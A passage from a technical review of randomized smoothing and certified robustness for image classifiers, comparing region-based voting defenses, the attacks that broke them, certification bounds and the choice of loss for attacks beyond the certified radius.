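The highest recent claims are hard to compare with the older ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, against 69.8% and 29.2% for an earlier method with the same type of noise. Its radius limits the sum of all the changes to pixel values, which restricts the attacker much more than a limit of the same size on straight-line distance. The method also passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of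 the network, so the figures are guarantees only if it also bounds the error of that approximation.

### Region-based classification

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, had already proposed a majority vote over random points near the image, but without a proof. They took adversarial versions of a handwritten 0 and classified 10,000 random points in a small cube around each. Most of the points got the label 0, which suggested that the adversarial images lay just across the decision boundary. Their defense therefore samples points uniformly from a cube around the input and returns the majority label. They chose the largest cube that did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, and did not retrain the network.

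Carlini and Wagner's attacks, aimed at a chosen wrong class, then succeeded on less than 20% of digits and 7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 100% for the network without the vote, which they had targeted. Cao and Gong also pushed the altered images further past the boundary, and doubling the change raised the success rate on digits to as much as 64%.

A stronger attack searches for an image whose neighbours the network also misclassifies. He, Li and Song built such an attack in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (2018) and reported that its examples evade region-based classification. HopSkipJump later broke the defense too, using only the defense's majority label.

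Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, used BPDA to attack a version that classifies one noisy copy instead of taking a vote. They tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class. The average probability of the target class reached 0.6 after about 35 steps when the noise could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, and after about 100 steps when the limit was 0.2. The attack also needed larger changes when there was more noise. A majority vote would also return the target label if more than half of the noisy copies received it.

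Uniform noise supports only a weak proof. When a cube of side s moves by δ, the fraction of its volume outside the original cube is at most the sum of the absolute values of δ's entries, divided by s. With two classes, the ideal vote is therefore safe if that sum is below s · (pA − ½). For s = 0.2 and a unanimous vote, the sum over all pixel values must be below 0.1. The attacker's usual budget on CIFAR-10 allows a sum of 96, so this kind of guarantee could not have supported Cao and Gong's results.

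### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Outside the radius, a smoothed classifier can have adversarial examples like any other model, and an attacker can use gradients to find them. Cohen and colleagues tried to maximise the average cross-entropy loss over noisy copies. Salman and colleagues instead averaged the true class's probability over the copies before taking the logarithm.

The order matters because the vote counts how many copies the attack fools, not how badly it fools them. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies:

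| True-class probabilities | Copies fooled | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.0001 | 1 | 4.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Averaging the losses makes the first result look far better for the attacker, although it fools only one copy. Averaging the probabilities ranks the two results correctly.

Salman and colleagues ran PGD with this loss on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. With one noisy copy per step, the attack did worse than ordinary PGD on the unsmoothed network. It improved as they added copies, up to about 128, which brought the measured accuracy closer to the certified accuracy. The certified accuracy of Salman and colleagues' own models was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' models under this attack. This comparison does rank the models, because the first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and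 the second is an upper bound.

They also tried estimating the gradient from the network's outputs alone, as NES does, but found this attack quite weak and suspected that the estimate was too noisy. That is plausible, since they used at most 128 noisy copies per step, far fewer than the thousands needed for an accurate estimate on a CIFAR-10 image. They did not try attacks such as HopSkipJump or RayS on the vote's final label, so their results provide little evidence of how well an attack that makes many queries would do beyond the radius.

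When certified and measured accuracy differ, either could be far from the true value. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found gaps of up to 30 percentage points and attributed them to a cautious statistical bound based on 200 samples. But it computed its attacks on a different model and then transferred them, and it measured their success only on inputs that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The gap would widen if the transferred attacks were weak, and leaving out the classifier's ordinary mistakes would also widen it.

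The certificate also covers only the chosen measure of distance. Rotating a photograph slightly can move it far outside the radius without changing what it shows. Sharad and colleagues describe the "shadow" attack, which makes larger changes that people do not notice and leads the defense to certify the wrong label. The proof still holds, because it guarantees only that the label stays the same for nearby inputs, whether or not that label is correct.
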